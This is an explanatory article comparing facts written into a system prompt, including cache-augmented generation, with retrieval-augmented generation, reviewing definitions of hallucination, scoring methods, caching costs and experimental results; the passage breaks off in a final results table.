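# Fixed Background Knowledge in the System Prompt versus Retrieval: Effects on Hallucination and Factual Consistency

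## How a model gets its facts, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model answers many factual questions correctly and gets others wrong in the same fluent tone. The wrong statements are usually called hallucinations. To reduce them, developers often supply facts from outside the model in one of two ways. They can write background facts into the system prompt, which is text that comes before the conversation and stays the same for every question. Or they can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages that fit the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Which method does better depends partly on which errors are counted,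 because researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different failures.

### Three places a fact can come from

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot when the shop opens. The answer can come from the weights, from a fixed text, or from passages that a search has just turned up. In symbols:

- p(y | q): the model has only the question. Whatever it gets right is parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights with no text supplied.
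- p(y | c, q): the model has a fixed context c, background facts that someone wrote into the system prompt in advance, followed by the question.
- p(y | q, R(q)): the model has the question and the passages that a search returned for it.

Here q is the question, y is a possible answer, and p is the probability that the model produces y when the material to the right of the bar is in its prompt. R is the search procedure, and R(q) is what it returns for q.

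Because the fixed text c is the same for every question, whoever writes it has to guess what people will ask or include everything. At the extreme, c is a whole document collection. This is called long-context prompting, and the operator can cache the model's processing of the text and reuse it. The retrieved text R(q) depends on the question, so nobody has to guess in advance, but a customer who rewords the question may get different passages and perhaps a different answer.

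Commercial chatbots already use fixed facts of this kind. Every conversation in the Claude apps begins with a system prompt, and Anthropic's *System prompts* page lists providing up-to-date information, such as the company's current models, as one of the prompt's purposes. One published prompt includes a notice about two models that Anthropic withdrew on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored on July 1. Those events fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or no information, and the notice states that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". The wording that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in August also includes an instruction to check for newer information when Claude can search, so one prompt can combine c with R(q).

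A model can also learn in training a fact that an earlier model was given in its system prompt. The system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model would otherwise deny it. In April 2026, Willison noticed that this line was no longer in the prompt for Claude 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026.

In *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2025) use "static knowledge embedding" to mean training facts into the weights, while other writers use "static" to describe text in the system prompt. The 2025 survey has a category for prompts, but describes it as a way to draw out knowledge the model already has. The export-control notice does not fit that description because it supplies a fact the weights lack.

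### Training and use are separate moments

The three formulas describe what happens when someone asks a question and the model answers. The model may have been trained with different text in its prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, for instance, developers train a model to reproduce example answers to example prompts, and those prompts can contain a fixed text, retrieved passages or neither. Pairing these three options for training with the same three for use gives nine combinations.

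| | No text in use | Fixed text in use | Retrieved text in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No text in training** | The model answers from its weights | An ordinary system prompt with facts in it | Ordinary RAG |
| **Fixed text in training** | The developer drops the text after training | The same text at both moments | Search takes the place of the text |
| **Retrieved text in training** | The developer switches search off after training | A fixed text takes the place of search | Search at both moments |

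Most published comparisons take one trained model and change only the text in its prompt. They therefore don't show how training the model on that text would have changed the results.

Two papers give reasons to expect the rows to matter. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) splits each example answer in the training data into single claims and sets aside those already in the prompt. Only the remaining claims have to come from parametric knowledge, so adding a text to the training prompt changes which claims in the same answer the model must supply from its weights. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), where "retrieve" means recall from the weights and not search, reports that the context in which a model learns a fact affects whether it can recall the fact later. Those experiments used controlled training examples, and learning from natural text may work differently.

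*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) varied both training and retrieval, testing a model with fine-tuning, with retrieval, with both and with neither on seven tasks about individual users. Fine-tuning alone beat retrieval alone on six tasks, by 3 to 19 points. On the seventh, the model had to pick which of two papers a user had cited, with the user's earlier papers as the only clue. It scored 0.500 with neither, which is chance, 0.549 with retrieval alone, 0.536 with fine-tuning alone, and 0.716 with both. The fine-tuning used other people's records, so it could teach the task but not the facts about the person in question. Retrieval supplied those facts, and the fine-tuned model made much better use of them. Even this study, though, did not compare different kinds of training text.

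### Faithful and false

The shop's system prompt lists its opening time as 9:00. The shop started opening at 10:00 last month, but nobody updated the prompt, so when a customer asks, the model answers 9:00.

The answer 9:00 is completely faithful, meaning it agrees with the supplied text, whether or not the text is true. It is also a factual hallucination, a claim that is false of the world. If the model says 9:00 to everyone, however they phrase the question and however long they have been chatting, it also has factual consistency, meaning it gives compatible facts across rewordings, turns and conversations. A fixed text can therefore make a model consistently wrong. (Research on summarizing often uses "factual consistency" to mean faithfulness instead.) If the model had answered 10:00 because its training data included the new hour, the answer would have been correct but unfaithful. This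 is a knowledge conflict, in which the text and the model's weights disagree.

Published definitions of hallucination differ. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes factuality from faithfulness and also describes an older pair of terms. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source cannot confirm. The survey's example of an extrinsic hallucination is an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, keeps both terms but redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. It treats factuality as a separate problem, so an answer that matches the training data or the prompt is not a hallucination even when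 it is false. By this definition, the 9:00 answer is not a hallucination. That is sensible for diagnosing the model, which did nothing wrong, but it is little help to the customer who finds the door locked.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition rests on three choices, which writers often leave unstated: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources disagree. They imagine a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call the reply a hallucination, but one who studies open questions would not. Retrieval and a fixed text both affect the second choice, because they give the model more information. Comparisons go wrong over the first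 choice, what counts as the truth. Liu and colleagues' worked example of RAG assumes that the retrieved documents are correct and override the model's memory, so an outdated opening hour in one of those documents would count as true. They also note that a model can improve on faithfulness while its factual accuracy gets worse.

A correct answer that rests on supplied text therefore needs three things. The fact must be in the text, the model must use it, and it must still be true. The probability that all three hold is a product:

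P(correct and grounded) = P(in the text) × P(used, if in the text) × P(still true, if in the text and used)

If each factor were 0.95, the product would be about 0.86. The shop fails only on the last factor, and improving the model's reading would not help it.

The second factor can be low even when the fact is in the prompt. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into long excerpts from Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. Gemini-2.5-flash found 98.4% of the facts that the text stated outright. Claude-4.5-haiku found 78.7%, and only 68% when the text filled its prompt.

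### How researchers score answers

For long answers the common method is to split the text into single claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. For an answer y,

f(y) = (claims in y that the knowledge source supports) / (all claims in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it does not decline. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, ChatGPT as it stood then scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71.5%, although copying from the right Wikipedia page would have earned it full marks.

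Claim-by-claim checking measures precision but not what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Bang and colleagues counter this in their long-answer test by also counting supported claims, up to a target of 32. Checking claims separately also doesn't show whether they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that blends two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supports every sentence for one Hanley or the other, so the paragraph scores 100%. FActScore also marks some supported facts as unsupported, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). Scores are also unreliable when the knowledge source is out of date.

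For short answers, researchers usually compare the model's reply with a reference answer, either by using a formula or by having another model judge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) tests how well this works on 900 answers from three small models that a human annotator had checked for truth. The annotator marked 499 as correct and 401 as hallucinated. A measure of word overlap with the reference missed 195 of the 401 hallucinated answers. A program that tests whether one text follows from another wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 correct ones, because it treats anything missing from a short reference as unsupported.

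Even capable model judges did better or worse depending on their instructions. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported an answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers. When the prompt told it to flag only contradictions and false specifics, it wrongly flagged 76, but the number of hallucinations it missed rose from 4 to 47. The same change reduced Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags from 84 to 54.

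A study that measures faithfulness can fairly penalize true statements that aren't in the supplied text. But if it compares fixed text with retrieval by scoring each method against the text that method supplied, it uses a different standard for each, and its result shows little about which method produces more false statements.

A refusal, or abstention, means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. It can count as a failure, as a success or not at all. Bang and colleagues report refusals separately in a test of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, so their results can be recalculated under other rules. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, defines the hallucination rate as the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals. The table applies this rule and others to two older models.

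| Share | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, among all questions | 83% | 4% |
| Correct answers, among all questions | 9% | 53% |
| Wrong answers, among questions attempted | 48% | 45% |
| Wrong answers, among all questions | 8% | 43% |
| Wrong answers, among wrong answers and refusals together | 9% | 91% |

Each of the last three rows could be called a "hallucination rate". The models are nearly equal on one of them, but GPT-4o is ten times worse on another, even though it answered six times as many questions correctly.

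Some scores directly reward refusal. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts both correct answers and correct abstentions as accurate, and one of its tests has 100 questions where abstaining is always correct, so a model that never answered would get full marks on it. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a cautious answer as free of hallucination. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that refused every question would score 100% on their faithfulness measure. In their own tests, when they told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make anything up, its faithfulness at full prompt length rose from 73% to 90%, but the share of plainly stated facts it found fell from 89% to 72%.

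## The case for loading a fixed text in advance

A shop with one branch and a short returns policy can fit everything its chatbot needs on a few pages, so the owner could put it all in the system prompt and do without search. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Do RAG*, recommend this approach for small companies' internal documents, FAQs and call centers. Their method, cache-augmented generation (CAG), loads the whole collection in advance and stores the model's processing of it, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the documents for each question.

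### What a fixed text offers

The main argument is that search sometimes fails. With retrieval, a fact reaches the model only if it is in the collection and the search also finds it:

P(in the prompt) = P(in the collection) × P(search returns it, if in the collection)

Loading the whole collection sets the last factor to 1. How much this helps depends on how good the search was. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (September 2024) reports tests on program code, fiction and scientific papers. A search that compared passages with the question by meaning left 5.7% of the relevant documents out of its top 20 passages. Adding a short explanatory note to each passage, running a keyword search as well, and re-ranking the results with a second model cut the failures to 1.9%. If a question needs two passages and the misses are independent, the model would lack at least one of them about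 11% of the time with the basic search and 4% with the improved one.

Search can also return the right passage without the context needed to interpret it. Anthropic gives the example of a financial filing in which a company reports that its revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter. After software splits the filing into passages, the one with this figure identifies neither the company nor the quarter. If the whole filing is in the prompt, the model can find both on the title page.

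Supporters also expect more consistent answers, since rewording a question can change what a search returns but not what a fixed text contains. Chan and colleagues list consistency among the method's advantages, though they didn't test it. A model can still give inconsistent answers from the same text. For example, if the owner loads an old returns policy along with the current one, the model can follow either.

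A fixed text also gives the operator editorial control, because somebody can read it line by line before any customer sees an answer based on it. An editor can read a searchable collection too, but can't check every combination of passages that a search might return. A collection of 1,000 passages contains about 166 million different sets of three. Most of those sets will never come up, but some that do will mislead. For example, "Customers may return any item within 30 days" is wrong if the search misses the sentence that excludes sale items. A fixed text also leaves a record that outsiders can check if the operator publishes it. Willison compared two versions of Anthropic's prompt and spotted that the company had removed the line about the US president.

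Agrawal and Kumar (2025), in *Enhancing Cache-Augmented Generation (CAG) with Adaptive Contextual Compression for Scalable Knowledge Integration*, make a similar case for organizations with well-defined internal collections, such as legal archives or medical records, where compliance and privacy matter most. They also argue that a system with a fixed text has fewer parts that can break. Its operator maintains a document, whereas a typical retrieval system needs software to split the documents, a model to turn the pieces into vectors, a database to hold them and a search procedure to rank them. Someone has to maintain these parts and work out which one failed when an answer is wrong.

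These arguments are good when the text is a few pages long, but they weaken as it grows. An editor can check ten pages every week, but probably not 500. The answers can still be wrong even if the editor has approved the text, because the model can overlook or misstate a sentence in it. The argument that no passage can be missed also applies only to the passages that somebody chose to load.

### How cache-augmented generation works

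Loading the entire collection in advance would take a lot of computation if the model had to process it again for every question, even a simple one about opening hours. CAG avoids this repetition by using a feature of how language models process text.

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the value is what they draw from it. To process token i, the model computes a third list, u_i, and compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far:

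output_i = Σ a_ij v_j, summed over j ≤ i, with a_ij proportional to exp(u_i · k_j / √d)

Here k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, d is the length of each key, and the weights a_ij add up to 1. (Engineers call u_i the "query", but every token has one, and it is different from the customer's question.) The sum stops at i, so a token's key and value depend only on the text up to and including that token. If the documents come first and the question last, the documents' keys and values are the same whatever the question is. The operator can therefore compute them once and store them as the key-value cache.

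Chan and colleagues describe the procedure in three phases, which break down into five steps:

1. **Encode.** The operator runs the fixed text c through the model once, which produces the cache C = KV-Encode(c).
2. **Store.** The operator saves C on disk or in memory.
3. **Append the question.** When a question q arrives, the model loads C and computes keys and values only for the question's own tokens, which go at the end of the cache.
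4. **Answer.** The model generates its reply from the cache and the question together.
5. **Cut back.** The software deletes everything after the last token of c. The next question starts from the same state, with nothing left over from the previous customer.

The fourth step produces the same result as processing the documents and the question together: M(c ⊕ q) = M(q | C), where M is the model and ⊕ means "followed by". So the cache saves time and money but doesn't change how accurate the answers are. CAG therefore has the same effect on hallucination as ordinary long-context prompting with the same text.

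Preloading a collection takes a lot of memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Chan and colleagues used, each token's keys and values take up 128 kilobytes at the usual 16-bit precision. An 85,000-token collection therefore needs about 11 gigabytes, although the text itself would fit in less than one megabyte. *CoinRAG* (2026) credits Chan and colleagues with being the first to preload an entire collection, and identifies "severe memory bloat" as the drawback. It traces the reuse of cached documents to earlier work from 2024. It also applies the name CAG to systems that cache each passage separately and still search for the right ones, so a paper that reports results for "CAG" may be testing a form of retrieval.

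### Prompt caching as a product

Large companies that rent out models manage the cache for developers and sell the same technique as prompt caching, which they did before the CAG paper appeared. Willison wrote in *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, his note on Anthropic's post of the same name, that Claude had gained the feature a month earlier, with reused tokens at about a tenth of the normal price. OpenAI announced its version on October 1 in *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), with a 50% discount. The discount now reaches 95% on some of OpenAI's models.

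The developer pays extra the first time, when the company writes the text to the cache, and much less for each reuse. If w is the price of writing and r the price of reusing, both as multiples of the normal price, then N questions cost

w + (N − 1) r

times what it costs to process the text once. OpenAI gives the example of w = 1.25 and r = 0.1. Ten questions then cost 2.15 times the price of one reading, compared with 10 times without the cache.

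Current prices on Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page make the case for a fixed text look stronger than it did in 2024, because reusing a whole cached collection can cost less than sending the model a small part of it uncached. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, or $5 to write them to a five-minute cache and $0.20 to reuse them. A 200,000-token collection therefore costs 80 cents per question without the cache. With the cache, the first question costs $1 and later ones cost 4 cents each. Sending 20 uncached passages of 800 tokens each from a retrieval system would cost 6.4 cents.

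This works only for a busy chatbot. Each use renews the five minutes, but if the next customer arrives after ten, the cache has expired and the operator pays the dollar again, more than it would pay without caching. A one-hour cache costs $1.60 to write. In a March interview about File Search, Google DeepMind's retrieval tool, a guest told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that putting everything into the prompt gets "expensive very, very fast". That criticism applies much more to a large collection or a chatbot with little traffic than to a small collection in constant use.

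Caching also restricts how developers write the prompt. Each token's key and value depend on everything before it, so changing a word makes the stored numbers useless from that point on. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put stable reference material first and anything that changes, such as the time of day, near the end. Anthropic describes a common mistake in which a developer includes a timestamp in the part of the prompt marked for caching. The timestamp differs with every request, so the developer pays for a new cache each time and never reuses one. Very short texts can't be cached. The minimum is 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4,096 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The higher minimum could rule out a shop's few pages, though caching a text that short would save very little.

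### The first experiment

Chan and colleagues tested CAG on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, SQuAD and HotPotQA. SQuAD questions have answers within a single passage, while HotPotQA questions require facts from more than one document. For SQuAD, they built three collections of 3 to 7 long documents and used 500 questions for each. The three HotPotQA collections had 16 to 64 shorter documents, with between 1,056 and 1,392 questions for each.

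Llama 3.1 8B answered every question. In one condition it had the whole collection in its prompt. In the others it had the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 passages from either a keyword search or an embedding search, which compares texts by meaning. The experiment involved no training on these texts, so the results concern using a fixed text, not training with one. The table compares CAG with the best setting of each search. The scores are BERTScores, where higher means closer to a reference answer.

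| Collection | Tokens | Whole text (CAG) | Best keyword search | Best embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, small | 21,000 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.758 |
| HotPotQA, medium | 43,000 | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.743 |
| HotPotQA, large | 85,000 | 0.741 | 0.754 | 0.741 |
| SQuAD, small | 21,000 | 0.770 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| SQuAD, medium | 32,000 | 0.738 | 0.730 | 0.731 |
| SQuAD, large | 50,000 | 0.773 | 0.766 | 0.759 |

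Loading the whole text scored highest in five of the six comparisons. On SQuAD its lead was always less than 0.01, and the paper gives no margins of error. The lead was larger on the two smaller HotPotQA collections. This fits the argument about search, because when a question needs two documents, a search can miss either one.

On the largest HotPotQA collection, keyword search overtook loading the whole text, although Chan and colleagues write that the gap between the methods "narrows slightly" as the data grows. From the smallest collection to the largest, the score for loading the whole text fell by 0.054 and the best keyword score by 0.014. The likely reason is that the largest collection was more than twice the length Llama 3.1 8B can use well. The model accepts 128,000 tokens, but the paper's introduction puts its effective limit at 32,000.

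Comparing CAG with the best of several search settings slightly favors search, because an operator wouldn't know in advance how many passages to retrieve. Even on the largest HotPotQA collection, CAG beat five of the eight settings. The questions may also have been unusually easy to search for, which Chan and colleagues infer from the success of plain keyword matching. Real customers haven't seen the documents and often word things differently, in which case keyword search would do worse.

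The paper also compares the time per question on HotPotQA. These figures, in seconds, include both the search and the answer:

| Method | 21,000 tokens | 43,000 tokens | 85,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, no cache | 9.32 | 26.37 | 92.08 |
| Whole text, with cache (CAG) | 0.85 | 1.41 | 2.26 |
| Keyword search, 3 passages | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Embedding search, 3 passages | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
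| Embedding search, 10 passages | 3.04 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

The paper's clearest result is that the cache made the whole-text method 11 times faster on the smallest collection and 41 times faster on the largest. On the largest, it cut the time per answer from about a minute and a half, which is too slow to be useful to a customer, to about two seconds, which is fine.

Chan and colleagues present the removal of search time as a main benefit of CAG, but their keyword search took only about a thousandth of a second. Answering from three passages found by keyword search was faster than CAG at every collection size, and took less than a third of the time on the largest. The cached text still slows each answer because the model has to compare every new token with all 85,000 keys.

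### Why this doesn't yet show fewer hallucinations

BERTScore measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer and doesn't count false statements. It uses a language model to turn each word in both texts into a vector, pairs each word with its closest match in the other text, and averages the similarities. If the reference is "The shop opens at 10:00", the false answer "The shop opens at 9:00" would score well because it matches almost word for word. The correct answer "Ten" would probably score lower. A score of 0.795 therefore doesn't mean that 79.5% of the answers were right, and a lead of 0.03 could reflect fewer errors or just wording closer to the reference.

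The choice of questions matters even more. Chan and colleagues first picked the documents and then used the questions that belonged to them, so every answer was in the loaded text. The experiment therefore did not test what the model does when the text lacks the answer, which is when a model is most likely to invent one. In a real deployment, someone has to guess what people will ask, and the advantage of never missing a loaded passage has to outweigh the failures on questions the text doesn't cover.

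The test also didn't include a run in which the model had only the question. Llama 3.1 8B probably learned some of these facts in training, since the questions come from Wikipedia, so we can't tell from the scores how many answers came from the text. The test had no false or outdated documents, so it doesn't show whether the model would repeat an error in the text. It didn't include reworded questions either, which would have shown whether the answers stayed the same.

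The experiment supports a narrower claim. When a small collection contained the answers, a small model from 2024 did about as well with the whole collection in its prompt as with good search results, and somewhat better when it had to combine documents. Later studies have compared the accuracy and cost of the two approaches using stronger models and longer texts.

### A fixed core with search for the rest

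Chan and colleagues admit that their method needs every relevant document to fit in the prompt, which makes it "impractical for significantly larger datasets". They expect longer prompts and better hardware to ease the problem. They also suggest, but did not test, loading a core text in advance and searching only when a question is unusual or very specific. The shop could keep its hours and returns policy in the system prompt and search the product catalog when somebody asks about a particular kettle.

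The difficulty is deciding when to search. Agrawal and Kumar propose a small program that compares each question with the loaded text and starts a search if the text doesn't seem to cover it. They also want the search to supply recent changes, since a stored cache doesn't include later edits. But if the program wrongly classifies the core text as sufficient, the model never gets the passage it needed, which is the problem that loading everything was supposed to solve. A simpler design would search every time and always keep the core text in the prompt, which would be somewhat slower but would ensure that the core facts are never missing.

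ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organizations, combines loading text in advance with retrieval. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the system puts uploaded documents in the prompt whole if they total less than 110,000 tokens. If a single document is longer, the system includes the first 110,000 tokens and makes the rest available only through search. If several documents together exceed the limit, it divides half of the space evenly among them and the other half according to how much of each is left. In a single manual that exceeds the limit, a warning on page 5 is therefore always in the prompt, but a warning on the last page is available only if the search finds it.

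### When a collection is small enough

The best-known rule, from Anthropic's 2024 post, is that developers can put a whole collection in the prompt and skip retrieval if it is smaller than 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. The company's own apps work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *What are projects?*, projects (workspaces with their own uploaded documents) on paid plans switch to retrieval when their documents approach the limit of what the prompt can hold. This raises a project's capacity by up to ten times.

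Google goes further, because many of its Gemini models accept a million tokens or more, roughly the length of eight novels. Its *Long context* guide recommends "providing all relevant information upfront" and caching it. The guide reports accuracy of up to about 99% when the model has to find a single fact, but lower and less predictable accuracy when it has to find several at once. Google suggests sending about 100 separate requests to find 100 facts with 99% accuracy. So even with a very long prompt, a customer who asks about one product may get a better answer than one who asks for a comparison of twelve.

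These limits depend mainly on how much text fits, so they are weak evidence of how much a model can use well, and the companies' advice has become more cautious. Anthropic's *Context windows* page now warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, which it calls "context rot". Elsewhere, Anthropic tells developers to treat prompt space as a limited resource with diminishing returns, and notes that the decline appears in every model, though more gently in some. OpenAI advises its business customers that fewer, more focused documents generally lead to more accurate answers, even though the system would accept more.

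The 200,000-token rule is therefore better understood as an upper limit than as a target. Google's guide recommends leaving out tokens the model doesn't need, which for the shop would mean removing last year's catalog from the system prompt even if it fits easily.

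## The case for retrieving when the question is asked

A collection too large for the prompt can't be supplied as fixed text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, or about 2.1 billion words, more than 2,000 times what fits in a million-token prompt. In training, their model retrieved only five or ten passages per question.

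### What search offers besides size

The operator of a retrieval system can replace a document without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues tested this by asking a model who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's copy, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. The answers therefore depended mostly on which copy the model used, and an outdated copy led to outdated answers.

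An operator can also edit a system prompt without retraining, so avoiding retraining is mainly an argument against storing facts in the weights. Compared with a fixed prompt, retrieval makes updates easier to process. Replacing one document among millions requires re-indexing only that document, whereas editing a cached prompt invalidates the cache for everything after the edit.

Retrieval also shows readers the supporting passages, so they can check an answer against them (*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System*, 2026). This helps only if the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search). In *Cited but Not Verified*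 (2026), research agents that searched more deeply became less accurate while surface measures of their citations stayed the same, so a long list of working links is weak evidence that a report is right.

Finally, retrieval gives the model only the text that seems relevant to the question. With typical settings, this is about 3,000 tokens, compared with up to 200,000 for a whole collection, so the model has less irrelevant text to confuse with the answer.

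### One question from start to finish

Suppose the shop has grown into a chain with thousands of products, and a customer asks whether she can return a kettle from the January sale. The policy still allows returns within 30 days but excludes clearance items. A full retrieval system handles her question in eight steps, each of which can introduce an error.

1. The software splits every document into passages. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) ran five open-source systems with passages of about 512 tokens and an overlap of 50 tokens. The overlap makes it less likely that a cut will separate the 30-day rule from its exception, but it can still happen. Filtering can also remove the answer before any search begins, as *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes.
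2. It indexes the passages, recording their words for keyword search and their vectors for search by meaning. If nobody re-indexes the policy after a change, the search will keep returning the old version.
3. Some systems rewrite the question. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, had GPT-4o write a short paragraph answering the question, then searched for passages that resembled it. This raised a ranking score from 66 to 81 out of 100 on claims to check against Wikipedia, but lowered it by two or three points on finance and grammar questions. A wrong guess in the paragraph can send the search in the wrong direction.
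4. The software searches by keyword and by meaning. Keyword search may miss the policy, because "send back" and "sale" share no words with "return" and "clearance". Search by meaning should find it, but could confuse two kettles whose product codes differ by a digit.
5. It merges the two lists of results. A passage can drop out here if only one search ranked it well.
6. A reranking model reads the question together with each candidate and sorts them again. In *From Logs to Faults*, it received up to 64 candidates, and six passages went on to the answering model. If the clearance rule comes seventh, the customer gets the wrong answer.
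7. The software inserts the chosen passages into the prompt. It may also remove what look like duplicates, and with them a passage that the model needs.
8. The model writes the answer, and can still misread what it has. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) examined errors in cases where the search had found the evidence, and traced 64.5% of them to the stages after retrieval and reranking.

Search by meaning scores a passage z for a question x by the dot product d(z) · q(x), where d(z) is the passage's vector and q(x) is the question's. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Which method works better depends on the task. On general-knowledge questions, the model that Lewis and colleagues built got 44.0% right with search by meaning and 31.8% with keyword search. When fact-checking claims, which are full of names, it did slightly better with keyword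 search (75.1%) than with search by meaning (74.5%).

To merge the results, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering*, use a standard formula based only on each passage's rank in the two lists:

score(z) = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + meaning rank)

A passage that ranks third in both lists scores 0.0317. One that ranks first in the keyword search and twelfth in the search by meaning scores 0.0303, so the formula favors passages that both searches rank highly.

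Small losses at each retrieval step add up. If splitting, indexing, search, reranking and insertion each independently kept the needed sentence 98% of the time, the sentence would reach the model about 90% of the time.

### The early evidence

The original RAG model worked differently from the pipeline above. It considered each retrieved passage separately and weighted the resulting answers by how well the passage matched the question:

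p(y | q) ≈ Σ p(z | q) p(y | q, z), summed over the top passages z

Lewis and colleagues trained both the answering model and the part that encoded questions, so the system used retrieved text during training as well as afterwards. With an answering model of only 400 million parameters, the system got 44.5% of one set of general-knowledge questions exactly right, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no search. In the same study, people compared 452 pairs of quiz clues. They judged the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the one written without it more factual in 7.1%.

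*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reported the first direct counts of hallucinations in conversation. The team trained versions of the same small model with and without retrieval, and tested them on topics absent from the training conversations. Researchers from the lab judged 100 replies from each version and found something false in 68.2% of replies without retrieval, compared with 7.9% to 21.5% with it, depending on the design.

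The judges also saw the passage each model had retrieved, so they could probably tell which replies came from a model with search. That might have influenced them, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 45 points. The version without retrieval said that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams, errors that a judge with no bias toward retrieval would also mark wrong. One version with retrieval gave his birth year correctly but called him the current manager of Monaco. He had already left the job, but the copy of Wikipedia it searched predated his departure.

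Retrieving more documents did not reduce hallucination. When Shuster and colleagues gave the best version 25 documents instead of 5, its hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%. Another version's rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%, but with 100 replies that difference could be due to chance. These models are very small by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

In *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024) studied a commercial product that turns a written request into an automated workflow. Hallucinations are easy to define here because each step or database table the model names either exists or doesn't. They fine-tuned four sizes of one model with and without retrieved suggestions in the prompt, and tested them on 157 requests from expert users.

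| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented steps | 14–16% | 2–7% |
| Invented tables | 19–21% | 2–4% |

A fixed text would have been impractical because there were tens of thousands of possible steps and each customer could add more. Retrieval also worked with unfamiliar names. In one customer's system, 76% of the steps had never appeared in training, but the chosen model invented only 2% of the steps it wrote. The rate was higher for tables, at 15%.

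With retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped making up names, but it didn't get noticeably better at choosing the right ones. Its overlap with the correct set of steps was 0.669 without retrieval and 0.672 with it.

Dodgson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Performance Baselines in Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation and System Prompting*, compare retrieval with a system prompt that assigns the model a role, so their study doesn't test fixed background knowledge. They asked a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 questions, mainly about LayerZero, a cryptocurrency project that launched around the model's knowledge cutoff. The entire system prompt was "You are an expert financial analyst specialising in cryptocurrencies and blockchain technology," with no facts about LayerZero.

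| | Unmodified model | Fine-tuned model | Model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a false claim, no system prompt | 89 | 157 | 9 |
| Sentences with a false claim, system prompt | 80 | 118 | 6 |
| Correct answers, no system prompt | 37 | 38 | 78 |
| Correct answers, system prompt | 24 | 28 | 81 |

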